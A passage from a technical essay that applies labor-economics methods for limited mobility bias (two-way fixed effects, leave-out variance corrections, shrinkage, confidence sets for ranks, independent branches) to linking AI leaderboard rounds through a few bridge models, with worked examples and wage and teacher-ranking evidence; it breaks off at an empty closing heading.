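The table assumes that only the bridge model gained from training on the published items. If the newcomers also trained on them and gained as much, round 2 was easier for every model in it, and the regression handles that correctly. If only the newcomers trained on them, their scores are too high, but the link is not biased.

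Out-of-date knowledge is harder to classify as an error, because that depends on what the ranking is meant to measure. ForecastBench, for example, has to compare new models with old ones trained before recent events. If the ranking is meant to measure skill apart from recent knowledge, an old bridge model makes the new models look too strong. If it is meant to show which model would do best today, the other old models are out of date too, and the estimated gaps between them and the new models are correct when the bridge and the other old models have been affected equally.

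With several bridge models, the error in the link is the average of their changes. If one of four bridge models improves by 8 points, the link shifts by 2, but if all four lose 8 points through ageing, it shifts by 8. Economists can separate general changes in pay from firm effects because many workers stay at one firm for years, but a round takes place only once, so we can't tell from its scores whether all the bridge models got worse or the round was harder.

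The assumption of fixed effects holds reasonably well in employment records. Lachowska and colleagues studied pay in Washington State from 2002 to 2014. Between the start and end of that period, worker effects correlated at 0.70 and firm effects at 0.74. Allowing firm effects to vary over time changed the results little, although the effects of new firms were less stable, with a correlation of 0.46 between 2003 and 2014.

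This is only partly reassuring for leaderboards. A high correlation shows that the order stayed similar, but it would not reveal a change that affected everyone equally. AI models also change differently from workers. A model that testers have downloaded stays the same, but a developer can replace a model on its own servers overnight. Testers can treat the updated version as a new model, which avoids the bias but leaves one fewer model linking the rounds.

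### When scores are on the wrong scale

Percentages near 0 or 100 break additivity. Suppose that round 2 raises every model's log-odds of solving a task by 2. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) In percentages, the apparent difference between the rounds then depends on which model is the bridge:

| Bridge model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Apparent round difference |
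|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 45% | 35 points |
| Average | 50% | 88% | 38 points |
| Strong | 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 points |

If the strong model is the only bridge, an analyst who works in percentages will conclude that round 2 was 8.5 points easier. A newcomer that solves 88% of the tasks in round 2 will get a corrected score of 79.5%, although it would have solved only 50% in round 1. If round 2 had been harder, such newcomers would have looked too weak instead. A bridge model that scores near 0% causes similar errors.

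In log-odds, all three bridge models give the same result. But log-odds are infinite for a model that solves every task or none, and rounds can still differ in how far they spread models apart.

Suppose round 2 multiplies every difference in ability by k, perhaps because its tasks depend more on the skill in question. With E as the bridge, the regression gives F this effect:

estimated α(F) = α(E) + k × [α(F) − α(E)]

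Newcomers that are better than the bridge model will be rated too high, and those that are worse will be rated too low. In the example, F scored 8 points more than E in round 2. If k is 1.5, that lead is only 5.3 points on round 1's scale. F's effect should then be 53.3 instead of 56, which puts it below B at 55. H's effect should be 45.3 instead of 44, which puts it just above D at 45.

Because new models usually beat an old bridge model, a round that stretches differences will exaggerate progress. METR, which evaluates AI models, has used two versions of its task suite that differ in this way. Evaluators can't detect a stretch with one bridge model, but they can with two that are far apart in ability, because the gap between them will be k times as large in the second round.

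### Interactions that bias and interactions that do not

Additivity can fail without biasing the comparison between rounds. *Paired movers* (Sorkin and Warwar, 2026) gives the example of workers randomly assigned to firms. Some workers will do unusually well at a particular firm, but these lasting worker-firm interactions, which economists call match effects, average out, so the data still give the right average effect for each firm. Likewise, model-by-round interactions add noise to a link but no bias, as long as they are unrelated to the choice of bridge models.

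A thin link biases the ranking if the bridge models and the newcomers are of different kinds. The users' guide cites evidence that the same firm can have different pay effects for men and women. Similarly, models that reason at length before answering might gain 10 points more than other models from the tasks in a new round. If all the bridge models are older ones that don't do this, every newcomer that does would score 10 points too high.

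Such differences can make a consistent ranking of rounds impossible. Kline shows that comparisons between pairs of firms can each be correct for the workers who moved between them and still contradict one another. On a leaderboard, round 2 might be easier than round 1 for one bridge model, round 3 easier than round 2 for another, and round 1 easier than round 3 for a third. Each result could be correct for its own model. Without the third bridge model, the first two would give a clear order with no sign of a problem.

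Sorkin and Warwar tested additivity with pairs of workers who moved from the same firm to the same new firm in the same year. If pay is additive, the pay gap between the two workers should be the same on average before and after the move, so a regression of the new gap on the old one should have a slope of 1. They used each pair's gap in an earlier year to remove the effect of temporary fluctuations in pay.

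The slope was 0.73 in nearly two million pairs from Brazil and 0.78 in 8,554 pairs from Veneto. For pairs who stayed at the same firm, the slopes were 0.96 and 0.94, so most of the drop below 1 came with the move. Sorkin and Warwar calculate that, if mobility is exogenous, the variance of match effects in Brazil is roughly two-fifths that of firm effects.

A leaderboard can use this test wherever several bridge models took part in the same two rounds. Running the regression in both directions can also help distinguish match effects from a stretched scale. If round 2 stretches the differences, the slope will be above 1 from round 1 to round 2 and below 1 in the other direction. If match effects are of similar size in both rounds, the slope will be below 1 in both directions. Sorkin and Warwar also ran their regression in reverse and got similar results, which counts against a simple change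 of scale between the old firms and the new ones. To remove sampling error, a tester could split each round's items in half and use one half to correct for the noise in the other.

### Tests of exogenous mobility

Economists most often check exogenous mobility with event-study plots of workers' average pay in the years before and after they change firms. Card, Heining and Kline introduced these plots for German wages in 2013. The plots would show a dip just before the move if workers left because of a temporary fall in pay, and faster growth before the move if they went to high-paying firms because their pay was already rising. The German plots showed neither. To apply this test to a leaderboard, an analyst would need bridge models with several scores before the retest, and most have only one.

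Abowd, McKinney and Schmutte (2017), in *Modeling Endogenous Mobility in Earnings Determination*, tested the assumption of exogenous mobility using residuals, the parts of pay that the regression leaves unexplained. If the assumption holds, a worker's residual in one job should not help predict what kind of firm the worker joins next, and the quality of a firm's future workers should not help predict its current residuals. They checked both predictions with records on 16 million workers in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

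The data rejected exogenous mobility. In the first test, the statistic was 1,169,205, against an expected value near 8,991 if the assumption held. The estimated firm effects contain some of the same errors as the residuals, which could produce a false rejection, but calculating the residuals from separate data still gave a statistic of 619,539. With 60 million observations, even small violations lead to rejection, so the statistics are weak evidence of how large the problem is. A more informative result is that, among workers who started in low-paying firms, those with low residuals tended to move to high-paying ones.

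Residuals are much less useful on a leaderboard. A model that was in only one round has a residual of exactly zero, because its own effect absorbs its error. An analyst therefore can't use residuals to check whether the retested models had been luckier than the rest. But testers have information that economists lack, because they know why they chose each bridge model. A written record of the selection rule would be better evidence than any test on the scores.

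Passing an event-study test is also weaker evidence than it seems. Sorkin and Warwar simulated a labor market in which workers chose jobs partly for their match effects, which violates exogenous mobility. They compared changes in pay with changes in estimated firm effects, and a slope of 1 counted as a pass. The slope was 0.99 for all movers, but only 0.57 for those who went directly from one job to another. Those movers had larger average gains in both pay and firm effects than people who had been unemployed between jobs, and combining the two groups made the overall slope steeper. A leaderboard check that combines different kinds of bridge models could hide a violation in the same way.

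### How much harm moderate violations do

Defenders of the two-way model accept that its assumptions are not exactly true but argue that the errors are small enough to tolerate. Kline tested this in the Veneto data by comparing the average change in pay for workers who moved between two firms with the change that the model predicts. After a correction for noise, the model accounted for about 84% of the variation across 9,459 pairs of firms with at least two movers each. When Kline also included pairs with a single mover, by estimating how noisy they were, the share fell to between 72% and 74%. Kline concludes that noise would be a bigger obstacle to predicting pay changes than the model's errors.

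The users' guide reports a similar finding from Sweden. A more flexible model showed interactions, lasting effects of past employers and violations of exogenous mobility, yet the additive model still approximated the variance of pay reasonably well. Sorkin and Warwar doubt this evidence. They fitted the flexible model to their own records and simulated data from it, but the simulated data didn't reproduce the slopes they had found for paired movers.

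The bias from some kinds of selection may also cancel out. Abowd and colleagues note that if match quality is unrelated to the types of worker and firm, the estimated effects are unbiased even when workers choose jobs based on match quality. A leaderboard would be in a similar position if developers published only their lucky results in every round. A bridge model's two scores would then be too high by about the same amount, and the round difference would be unaffected. Retesting only the winners inflates just the first score, so the round difference is biased.

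The defense is much weaker for a leaderboard with few bridge models. A model can fit thousands of pairs of firms well on average and still have large errors for some of them. Those errors matter little to an economist who wants a national variance, but on a leaderboard a single one can misplace a whole cohort. Kline's evidence also comes from the parts of the network where the fit can be checked. It can't be checked for about 44% of the firms in the Veneto data, because each firm's effect depends on a single link that the model fits exactly.

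Kline suggests that researchers could assume a limit on how large the selection might be and check which conclusions would still hold. This is easy to do for a single link. A is 6 points ahead of F, so F would overtake A if E had improved by more than 6 points between the rounds, perhaps through an update. If testers had retested E because of a lucky first score, F's estimated effect would be too high, and correcting it would widen A's lead.

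## Corrections from labor economics and what they can repair

Economists have several ways to correct limited mobility bias, and a hypothetical leaderboard of thirty models and four rounds illustrates the effect of each. Three bridge models connect rounds 1 and 2, two connect rounds 2 and 3, and one connects rounds 3 and 4. Each round also has six models that appear in no other round.

```
Round 1 ===3=== Round 2 ===2=== Round 3 ---1--- Round 4
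```

The regression estimates 33 quantities from 36 scores, which leaves three residual degrees of freedom. Two of them come from the join with three bridge models and one from the join with two. If the estimated round effects are 0, 8, 14 and 24 points, their variance is 76.75, part of which is noise.

### Subtracting an average amount of noise

Andrews and colleagues proposed a correction that works if all the errors have the same variance, s²:

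1. Divide the sum of the squared residuals by the residual degrees of freedom to estimate s².
2. Use that estimate and the graph to calculate the bias, trace(QV).
3. Subtract the bias from the uncorrected variance.

If the four rounds count equally, the bias is the sum of the variances of the six estimated round differences, divided by 16. That equals 0.75s², half of which comes from the join between rounds 3 and 4. If s² is estimated from the residuals as 9, the bias is 6.75 and the corrected variance of the round effects is 70, so their standard deviation falls only from 8.8 to 8.4 points.

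The correction is very uncertain. With three degrees of freedom and normal errors, the 95% interval for s² runs from 2.9 to 125, so the right amount to subtract could be anywhere from 2.2 to 94, and subtracting 94 would leave a negative variance.

The correction also relies on the assumption of equal variances. The join with one bridge model contributes none of the three degrees of freedom, so the analyst measures the noise in rounds 1 to 3 and assumes that round 4 has the same amount. But the variance of a percentage score depends on the score itself. On 280 independent tasks, the sampling error is 3.0 points for a model that solves half of them and 1.3 points for one that solves 95%. If the single bridge model scored about 95% in both rounds, the correction would probably subtract too much.

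### Leaving out one observation at a time

Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten removed the need for equal variances in *Leave-out estimation of variance components*. Their estimator gives each observation i its own error variance:

corrected variance = uncorrected variance − Σ B(i) σ̂²(i)

σ̂²(i) = y(i) × [y(i) − prediction of y(i) from the other observations]

Here B(i) is the weight of observation i's error variance in the bias. The prediction has the same average as y(i) but contains none of y(i)'s error, so the average of the product is the variance of that error.

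On a leaderboard, the observations can be the gains of the bridge models from one round to the next. Suppose, as in the earlier variation on the two-round example, that D gained 18 points and E gained 22. The estimated round difference is 20, and its square is 400. The two error variances are then:

- for D, 18 × (18 − 22) = −72
- for E, 22 × (22 − 18) = 88

Each has a weight of 1/4, so the correction is 4 and the corrected square is 396. This is just 18 × 22. Because the errors in the two gains are independent, their product is on average the square of the true round difference, even if one model's scores are much noisier than the other's. (No variance can really be −72, but the individual estimates only have to be right on average, and the analyst uses only their weighted sum.)

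### Why one bridge model is not enough

A correction that multiplies one bridge model's gain by another's can't be applied when there is only one bridge model. In the thirty-model leaderboard, the only bridge model between rounds 3 and 4 gained 10 points, and how much of that was luck can't be estimated from any other score.

The same problem appears in the shortcut that analysts use to avoid refitting the regression for every observation. The shortcut divides each residual by 1 − P, where P is the leverage. A lone bridge model has a leverage of 1, so the divisor is zero. Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten proved that when an observation has a leverage of 1, there are some variances or covariances of the effects that no method can estimate without bias unless the analyst adds assumptions.

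The method therefore needs a leave-one-out connected set, which stays connected when any single observation is removed. Economists obtain one by dropping firms linked to the rest by only one mover. The same pruning would remove round 4 from the leaderboard, along with the six models that took part only in that round, so the corrected variance would describe only the other three rounds. The removed models are probably the newest, which readers care about most.

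Standard errors for the corrected variance require still more bridge models, because the formula needs two separate predictions for each observation. For rounds joined in a chain, the minimum numbers are:

| Bridge models at the thinnest join | What the leave-out method can give |
|---|---|
| 1 | No correction that includes this join |
| 2 | An unbiased correction |
| 3 | Also a standard error, but possibly too large |
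| 4 | Also a standard error without this upward bias |

These are the minimums for calculating the formulas. The confidence intervals also depend on large-sample approximations, which four rounds can't support.

The leave-out method also can't correct the variance of the model effects here. 24 of the 30 models have only one score, and each of these scores has a leverage of 1 because the model's own effect fits it exactly.

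### Leaving out a whole model-round pair

An analyst who has the result for every item can leave out one item and keep the rounds connected, but this corrects only for sampling error. Suppose the single bridge model answered 280 items in round 4. Leaving one out still leaves 279 to connect the rounds. However, a model-by-round interaction affects all the items the model answered in that round, so the remaining 279 contain the same interaction as the one left out, and the formula treats it as part of the true round difference.

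Suppose again that sampling error contributes 5 of the 9 squared points in s² and interaction contributes 4. With one bridge model, noise adds 18 to the squared round difference. Leaving out single items removes the 10 that come from sampling error. The 8 that come from interaction remain, so two equally hard rounds would still typically seem to differ by 2.8 points.

*Leave-out estimation of variance components* proposes leaving out every observation whose error may be related to that of the observation being predicted. For wages, that means all of a worker's years at one firm. For a leaderboard, it means all of a model's items in one round, including repeated runs. If only one bridge model connects two rounds, leaving out all its items in either round disconnects them, even when item-level data are available.

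The article also suggests a simpler procedure, averaging the observations within each pair and then leaving out one average at a time. Most leaderboards already publish such averages. Neither procedure helps if the errors are related across all the bridge models, because the analyst would then have to leave out all those models together, which would disconnect the round from the others.

### Assuming that some rounds or models are alike

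Another approach is to estimate fewer effects. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2019) sort firms into a small number of classes with similar wage distributions, then estimate an effect for each class rather than each firm. Every worker who moves between two classes therefore helps to compare them. Each combination of worker type and firm class can have its own average wage, so the method can handle interactions between the two. It can also compare firms that aren't linked by any chain of worker moves.

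Four rounds are too few for this. Putting rounds 3 and 4 in one class would fix the thin join only by assuming that the two rounds were equally hard. Similar score distributions would not justify that assumption, because scores also depend on how strong the models in each round were. The analyst could instead group models, for example by treating all versions of a product as one type. That would create many more bridges but would assume that new versions are no better than old ones.

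Correlated random effects are another option. As Bonhomme and colleagues explain, the analyst specifies a distribution for the worker and firm effects, estimates its parameters, and calculates the variances from them. "Correlated" means that the distribution allows strong models to be concentrated in hard rounds. But four rounds provide only four draws from the distribution of round effects. Even if the analyst knew all four effects exactly and the distribution was normal, the 95% interval for its standard deviation would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate.

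Bonhomme and colleagues advise researchers to report a bias correction for the quantity they want to know and a sub-sampling plot. The researcher makes the plot by removing a growing share of each firm's movers at random and recalculating the result each time. If the result changes steadily as more movers are removed, the bias probably matters. On the thirty-model leaderboard, removing one bridge model from each of the first two joins would raise the expected bias from 6.75 to 9.6. The plot couldn't test the join between rounds 3 and 4, because removing its only bridge model would disconnect round 4.

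### A corrected variance leaves the ranking unchanged

The corrections above change a variance or a covariance, but not the model effects. After the analyst reduces the variance of the round effects from 76.75 to 70, the regression still subtracts 24 points from every score in round 4, and all thirty models keep their ranks.

Bonhomme and colleagues point out that some results need less correction. For example, the noise is likely to average out when a researcher compares the average firm effects of two groups. That is a reasonable expectation when many separate moves connect the groups, but it doesn't apply to two cohorts of models connected by only one bridge model.

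To improve a ranking, an analyst has to change the estimates or report how uncertain the ranks are. Shrinkage changes the estimates, while confidence sets for ranks and Kline's branches describe the ranks' uncertainty.

### Shrinking the model effects

To see how far shrinkage pulls an estimate toward the group average, suppose that every model has one score from the same round and that the models' true abilities have a standard deviation of σ:

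shrunken effect = w × estimate + (1 − w) × group average, where w = σ²/(σ² + s²)

With σ = 6 and s = 3, w is 0.8, so an estimate 10 points above the average shrinks to 8 points above it. The models' order doesn't change if they all have the same w and the same group average, but it can change if some estimates are noisier than others or the groups have different averages.

Cheng, Ho and Schorfheide (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility*, extended shrinkage to two-way models. They start with a normal prior distribution for all the effects. Its settings are the average effect, how tightly each of the two sets of effects clusters, and how strongly the effects of matched pairs are correlated. On a leaderboard, the correlation would be negative if strong models took part in hard rounds. Apart from the choice of baseline, their formula is a weighted average:

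shrunken effects = (L + Λ)⁻¹ × (L × least-squares estimates + Λ × prior averages)

L is the Laplacian matrix of the graph of models and rounds, and Λ describes how strongly the prior pulls the effects toward their averages. L is large where the graph has many links, so the data dominate there. Where only a few links connect two parts of the graph, L is small and the prior dominates.

Cheng and colleagues choose the settings that minimize an estimate of the average squared error, so the analyst doesn't have to guess them. This estimate adds the squared bias that shrinkage causes to the variance that remains. They calculate the squared bias by squaring noisy estimates and subtracting the expected noise, which is the same operation as correcting a variance.

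In large samples, these settings provably do about as well as the best possible ones, even if the prior is wrong. But the proof requires the numbers of units on both sides, such as students and teachers, to grow together, and a leaderboard with four rounds is far from that. The criterion is also an average over all the effects, so a method can have a low average error and still put two cohorts in the wrong order.

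Shrinking one set of effects while ignoring the other can make estimates worse. Cheng and colleagues simulated schools in which able students tended to have good teachers. A widely used method that shrinks teacher effects but assumes all students are equally able could do worse than ordinary least squares, because it attributed students' ability to their teachers. An analyst who assumed every round had an equally strong field would make the same mistake.

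### How assumed cohort averages can decide the order

The two-round example shows how much can depend on the prior. A, B, C and D took part only in round 1 and averaged 53, while F, G, H and I took part only in round 2 and averaged 69.5. The bridge model, E, gained 22 points. Suppose that s = 3 and σ = 6, and that the analyst treats E as part of neither cohort and doesn't shrink it.

The analyst now has two estimates of the round difference. The first is E's gain of 22 points, which has a variance of 2s², or 18. The second is the 16.5-point gap between the cohort averages, which the analyst can attribute entirely to the rounds by assuming that the cohorts are equally able on average. Its variance is 2(σ² + s²)/4, or 22.5. If the analyst weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, E's gain gets 5/9 of the weight and the cohort averages get 4/9, so the combined estimate is 19.6.

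If the analyst assumes instead that the newcomers are 10 points better on average, the cohort averages imply a round difference of only 6.5, and the combined estimate is 15.1. A third possibility is to make no assumption about the gap between the cohorts and estimate each cohort's average separately. The round difference then depends on E alone. After shrinkage, the leading models have these effects:

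| Assumed advantage of the newcomers | Round difference | A | B | F | G | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 59.9 | 54.3 | 57.1 | 53.9 | A, F, B, G |
| 10 points | 15.1 | 59.3 | 53.7 | 62.1 | 58.9 | F, A, G, B |
| No assumption | 22.0 | 60.2 | 54.6 | 54.3 | 51.1 | A, B, F, G |

All three rows use the same scores, but whether F ranks above A depends on how much progress the analyst assumed between the rounds.

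With n models in each cohort and b bridge models, the share of the weight that depends on the assumption is:

[n/(σ² + s²)] / [n/(σ² + s²) + b/s²]

Adding more models increases this share because it makes the cohort averages more precise. With one bridge model, the share is 44% for four models on each side, 83% for 25, and 95% for 100. A large leaderboard with few bridge models can therefore have narrow error bars that come almost entirely from an assumption about the cohorts. More bridge models reduce the share. If four bridge models had each gained 22 points, the share would be 17%. A would then stay ahead of F under either assumption, by 4.1 points if the cohorts were equal and by 0.7 if the newcomers were 10 points better.

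Making no assumption about the gap is only a partial solution, because the comparison then depends again on a single model's two scores. Cheng and colleagues compromise by letting the prior averages depend on known characteristics, such as a teacher's years of experience, and estimating the effect of each characteristic from the data. For AI models, the obvious characteristic is the release date. If each round includes models of different ages, the analyst can estimate the rate of progress within rounds and use it to predict the gap between cohorts. This assumes that progress was equally fast between rounds. If all the models in a round came out at the same time, release dates add no information.

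### Confidence sets for ranks

A confidence set for a rank is the range of places that a model could plausibly hold. Mogstad and colleagues (2024) construct such sets from the differences between pairs of estimates:

1. Calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the chosen model and every other model, wide enough that all the intervals are likely to be right at once.
2. Count the models that are clearly better. The best possible rank is one more than that number.
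3. Count the models that are clearly worse. The worst possible rank is the total number of models minus that number.

In the two-round example without shrinkage, each model has eight rivals. If s is known to be 3, the Bonferroni correction for eight comparisons raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 1.96 to 2.73. To count as clear, a gap must then exceed 11.6 points between models in the same round, or 16.4 points between models from different rounds. A is clearly better than C, D, E, H and I, and no model is clearly better than A, so its rank is between 1 and 4. F is clearly better only than H and I, so its rank is between 1 and 7. If all nine rank ranges have to be right at once, the multiplier rises to 3.20 and the ranges widen to 1–6 for A and 1–8 for F.

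These calculations need the covariances of the estimates. A reader who had only the standard errors and treated the estimates as independent would not find F clearly better than any model, and F's range would be 1 to 9. Kline mentions that missing covariances were one reason Mogstad and colleagues focused on simpler estimates in studying social mobility in American neighborhoods.

A confidence set accounts only for the errors included in s, not for a biased choice of bridge model or an interaction the analyst left out. With a single bridge model, s can't be estimated from the scores and has to come from another source.

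### Publishing independent branches

In December 2025, Kline proposed that researchers split their data into parts that each connect all the firms, and publish the independent estimates from each part so that others can judge the noise for themselves. Kline calls these parts branches. The procedure has four steps:

1. Remove the firms that are too weakly connected to the rest.
2. Find as many spanning trees as possible that share no links. A spanning tree connects every firm with the smallest possible number of links.
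3. Add any remaining links to the last tree.
4. Estimate the firm effects separately from each branch, and publish these estimates together with each branch's contribution to the overall result.

If D and E both linked the two rounds, each could form a branch. D's gain of 18 points gives F an effect of 60, and E's gain of 22 gives F an effect of 56. A's effect is 62 in both branches, so readers could see that its lead over F is 2 points with D as the bridge and 6 with E.

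The thirty-model leaderboard has only one branch, because every spanning tree needs the single link between rounds 3 and 4. If the errors of different bridge models are independent, having at least two bridge models at every join would give it two branches. Kline's weaker assumption allows workers who move between the same two firms to have related errors, so it puts them all in the same branch. Under that rule, four rounds can have at most two branches, because each tree needs three links and there are only six pairs of rounds. Having two branches would therefore require every pair to share a bridge model.

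Branches also show less of the uncertainty on a leaderboard than they do for wages. Kline estimates firm effects, and subtracting a worker's old pay from the new removes the worker effect. Leaderboard readers want the model effects, and a model that took part in one round has only one score, which appears in every branch. If F was lucky in round 2, both of its estimated effects, 60 and 56, are too high. The difference between the branches reflects only the error in the link, so the operator would have to report the error in F's own score separately.

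With thirty models, the operator could easily publish all the variances and covariances instead of the branches. But those figures would depend on the operator's estimate of the noise, while the branches let readers see how far the bridge models disagree.

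## What employment and school records show

Pay records cover millions of workers, so economists can see how large limited mobility bias is in practice by comparing corrected and uncorrected results. Most of this evidence concerns variances, but a study of North Carolina teachers also shows how far individual ranks can move.

### The bias in five countries

A 2018 review by Card and three coauthors attributed about 20% of pay variance to stable differences between firms. Bonhomme and colleagues point out in their study of five countries that none of the empirical papers in that review had corrected for limited mobility bias. To see how much this mattered, they prepared each country's records in the same way, keeping private-sector workers aged 25 to 60 who earned at least 32.5% of the national average and following them for six years. The American data, from tax records, include 55 million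 workers in the largest connected set.

The table gives their results as percentages of the variance of log pay. "Sorting" is the covariance term, 2 Cov(α, ψ), which is positive when high-wage workers tend to work at high-wage firms. "Equal variance" is the correction by Andrews and colleagues, and "random effects" is the correlated random-effects method.

| Country | Firm effects: uncorrected | Equal variance | Random effects | Sorting: uncorrected | Equal variance | Random effects |
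|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 18.7 | 15.3 | 11.7 | 4.7 | 10.5 | 19.6 |
| Italy | 23.1 | 17.5 | 12.8 | −1.3 | 8.7 | 20.0 |
| Norway | 24.4 | 13.9 | 11.7 | −7.7 | 11.3 | 16.8 |
| Sweden | 14.6 | 8.2 | 5.0 | −8.1 | 3.9 | 10.3 |
| United States | 12.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 1.1 | 13.5 | 15.0 |

Both corrections lower the share of firm effects in every country, by about half in the United States. Sorting is negative in three countries before correction and positive in all five afterwards. Firm effects seem to matter more than sorting in every country without correction, but less in every country under the random-effects estimates.

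The bias also affects comparisons between countries. Norway has the largest uncorrected share of firm effects, but its share is smaller than Italy's and Austria's after the equal-variance correction.

Shorter periods contain fewer job changes, which makes the bias worse. With three years of Norwegian data, the uncorrected estimates rise to 37.8% for firm effects and fall to −41.3% for sorting. The random-effects estimates are 11.4% for firm effects and 12.2% for sorting, much closer to the six-year results. In American data covering only two years, the uncorrected estimates are above 20% for firm effects and below −20% for sorting.

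Trends can be more reliable than levels. In the United States, the bias was about the same size in 2001–2006 as in 2010–2015, so it largely canceled out of the change between the two periods. This requires mobility to stay similar over time. The bias may not cancel on a leaderboard, which may have six bridge models at one join and only one at the next.

### Removing workers who changed jobs

Differences between countries or periods could have other causes, so Bonhomme and colleagues also ran an experiment on the Swedish data. They selected firms with at least 15 movers each (45 on average) and randomly deleted movers from each firm. They compared the same set of firms each time and averaged the results over twenty repetitions.

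With all the movers, firm effects accounted for 6% of the variance of pay. With only a fifth of them, the uncorrected estimate for the same firms was 13%. The sorting estimate fell from about 3% to a large negative number. Keeping 22% of the movers left about ten per firm, roughly the average in the full Swedish sample, so the reduced data were not unusually thin.

The corrected estimates barely changed on average. Individual repetitions varied more, especially with the equal-variance and leave-out corrections, so a method that works well on average can still give a poor estimate in a single sparse dataset.

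Andrews and colleagues had found a similar pattern in German records in 2012. Their plot, reproduced in the users' guide by Bonhomme and colleagues, shows that in each of three regions the correlation between worker and firm effects is low or negative in small samples and clearly positive in large ones.

### What discarding weakly connected firms changes

The leave-out correction can't handle some firms in the Veneto data for 1999 and 2001. Discarding them leaves 42,489 of 73,933 firms. Kline examined whether dropping so many firms changes the results.

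Among the firms that remain, the correction lowers the standard deviation of firm effects from 18.9 to 15.5 log points (hundredths of a unit of log pay). This reduces the estimated pay gain from moving to a firm one standard deviation higher from about 21% to 17%.

No one can measure the noise in the wage changes that link the discarded firms to the rest of the full connected set, but it can be bounded. The standard deviation would be 18.5 log points if those changes contained no noise, 14.2 if they were all noise, and 16.4 if they were as noisy as the average for other movers. Kline concludes that discarding the firms loses little. The correlation between worker and firm effects is less certain. It is 0.28 in the smaller set but could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.40 in the full one.

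A stricter rule, which keeps only firms that stay connected after the removal of any two observations, discards another 43% of the firms, but the variance of firm effects falls only from 0.0240 to 0.0238. One reason is that weakly connected firms usually have few employees, and the variance weights each firm by its employment. Another is that chance largely determines which small firms have a second mover.

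Discarding firms by size is riskier. When Bonhomme and colleagues kept only American firms with at least 50 workers, the average number of movers per firm rose from about 5 to 45. But this left only one firm in twenty and two-thirds of the workers, and the uncorrected estimate of sorting was still noticeably biased. Large firms may also have different pay policies from small ones, so the restriction can replace one bias with another.

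### Firm effects that change over time

Results from Washington State also show that the choice of firms can matter. Lachowska and colleagues used two methods, both with the leave-out correction, to measure how the variance of firm effects changed between 2002–2003 and 2013–2014. When they ran a separate regression for each two-year period, the variance fell from 0.032 to 0.025. When they ran one regression on all 13 years and gave each firm a separate effect for every year, the variance rose, reaching 0.052 in the last two years.

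The single regression could use job changes from any year to connect firms, so it covered about 66,000 firms in the last period instead of 26,000. Lachowska and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the two estimates to this difference in coverage. So even the direction of a trend can depend on which firms are connected well enough to include.

Their data also show that noise can look like drift. Letting firm effects vary by year means estimating more effects from the same workers. Without correction, this raised firm effects' share of pay variance from 11.7% to 14.0%. With correction, the share rose only from 10.6% to 11.6%, so more than half of the apparent increase was noise. An analyst who lets each AI model's ability change between rounds should expect the same problem.

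The bias was smaller when Lachowska and colleagues pooled more years of data. The uncorrected variance of firm effects was 50% too high in the first two-year period, which had about six movers per firm, and about 10% too high over 13 years, which had eleven. The correction stopped shrinking at about ten movers per firm. The researchers recommend the number of movers per firm as a better guide to the bias than the number of years, but caution that it is not a strict rule.

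In the five-country results, Sweden had about ten movers per firm and Italy about four, yet the uncorrected share of firm effects was 78% above the equal-variance estimate in Sweden and only 32% above it in Italy. The average number of movers per firm doesn't show which firms are linked by only a few movers or how noisy the wages are.

### How teacher rankings change

Cheng and colleagues studied rankings directly, using the math scores of 41,243 North Carolina students in 2017 and 2018. Each student had two scores, and the students linked 5,332 teachers in 258 schools. Few students linked teachers in different schools, so the graph was nearly disconnected. Its connectivity, measured by λ₂, was only 0.00017, far lower than in the older North Carolina data that Jochmans and Weidner studied.

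Least squares gave a correlation of −0.28 between student effects and teacher effects, as if stronger students tended to have weaker teachers. Shrinkage changed the correlation to 0.12 and reduced the variance of the teacher effects to about a fifth.

The real data can't show which estimate is right, so Cheng and colleagues simulated schools with similar connectivity and a known correlation. When 5% of teachers changed schools between the two years, the true correlation was 0.15, but least squares gave −0.23 and shrinkage gave 0.19. When 12% changed schools, the least-squares estimate rose to 0.02, against a true value of 0.14.

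The choice of method also had a large effect on individual teachers. Cheng and colleagues divided the teachers into fifths under each method and counted how many moved:

| Difference between the two rankings | Teachers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same fifth | 2,244 | 42% |
| One fifth apart | 2,140 | 40% |
| Two or three fifths apart | 909 | 17% |
| Opposite ends | 39 | 1% |

Only 55% of the teachers in the top fifth under least squares stayed there after shrinkage. Cheng and colleagues note that schools often use such rankings to set pay. The table measures disagreement between the methods, not error, but in most of the simulations shrinkage at least halved the typical error in a teacher's estimated effect.

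### Where economists disagree

Economists agree on the direction of the bias but not on how much of it each correction removes. Bonhomme and colleagues find the methods broadly similar. Their own estimates of sorting, as a percentage of the variance of pay in the leave-one-out connected set, show that this depends on the amount of data:

| Data | Equal variance | Leave-out | Random effects |
|---|---|---|---|
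| Austria, six years | 13.5 | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| Austria, three years | 9.7 | 3.2 | 16.2 |
| Italy, six years | 11.1 | 11.2 | 19.3 |
| Italy, three years | 8.8 | 16.1 | 17.2 |

The first two methods almost agree with six years of data, but with three years they differ by about 7 points, in opposite directions in the two countries. Correcting the estimate of sorting does not always make it positive. In the largest connected set for Sweden, the three-year equal-variance estimate is still −5.4%.

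Kline is skeptical of methods that sort firms into groups. Kline argues that it is implausible for large groups of firms to pay exactly the same premium, and that ignoring differences within groups makes firm effects look too small. These methods also group firms by the wages they pay, which partly reflect whom they hire. In Swedish data, an earlier grouping method gave firm effects a share of 2.6%, 3.4% or 4.1%, depending on how the researchers formed the groups.

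Bonhomme and colleagues address part of this criticism with a random-effects method that allows firms in the same group to differ. They also report that using 50 groups instead of 10 left the American results nearly unchanged. In the Swedish experiment, the random-effects estimates varied less than those of the other corrections. Kline accepts that the method may be useful in small samples, or where the leave-out method would discard too many firms, but its precision comes from extra assumptions.

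Kline also objects to reporting shares of variance, because a share depends on how noisy pay is as well as on how much firms differ. In the six-year leave-out estimates, firm effects account for 15.7% of the variance in Italy and 5.8% in the United States. But the standard deviation of firm effects is about 16 log points in both countries, and the American share is smaller because total variance is much larger there. For the same reason, a leaderboard operator should report differences between rounds in points rather than as a share of the spread in scores.

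### What carries over to leaderboards

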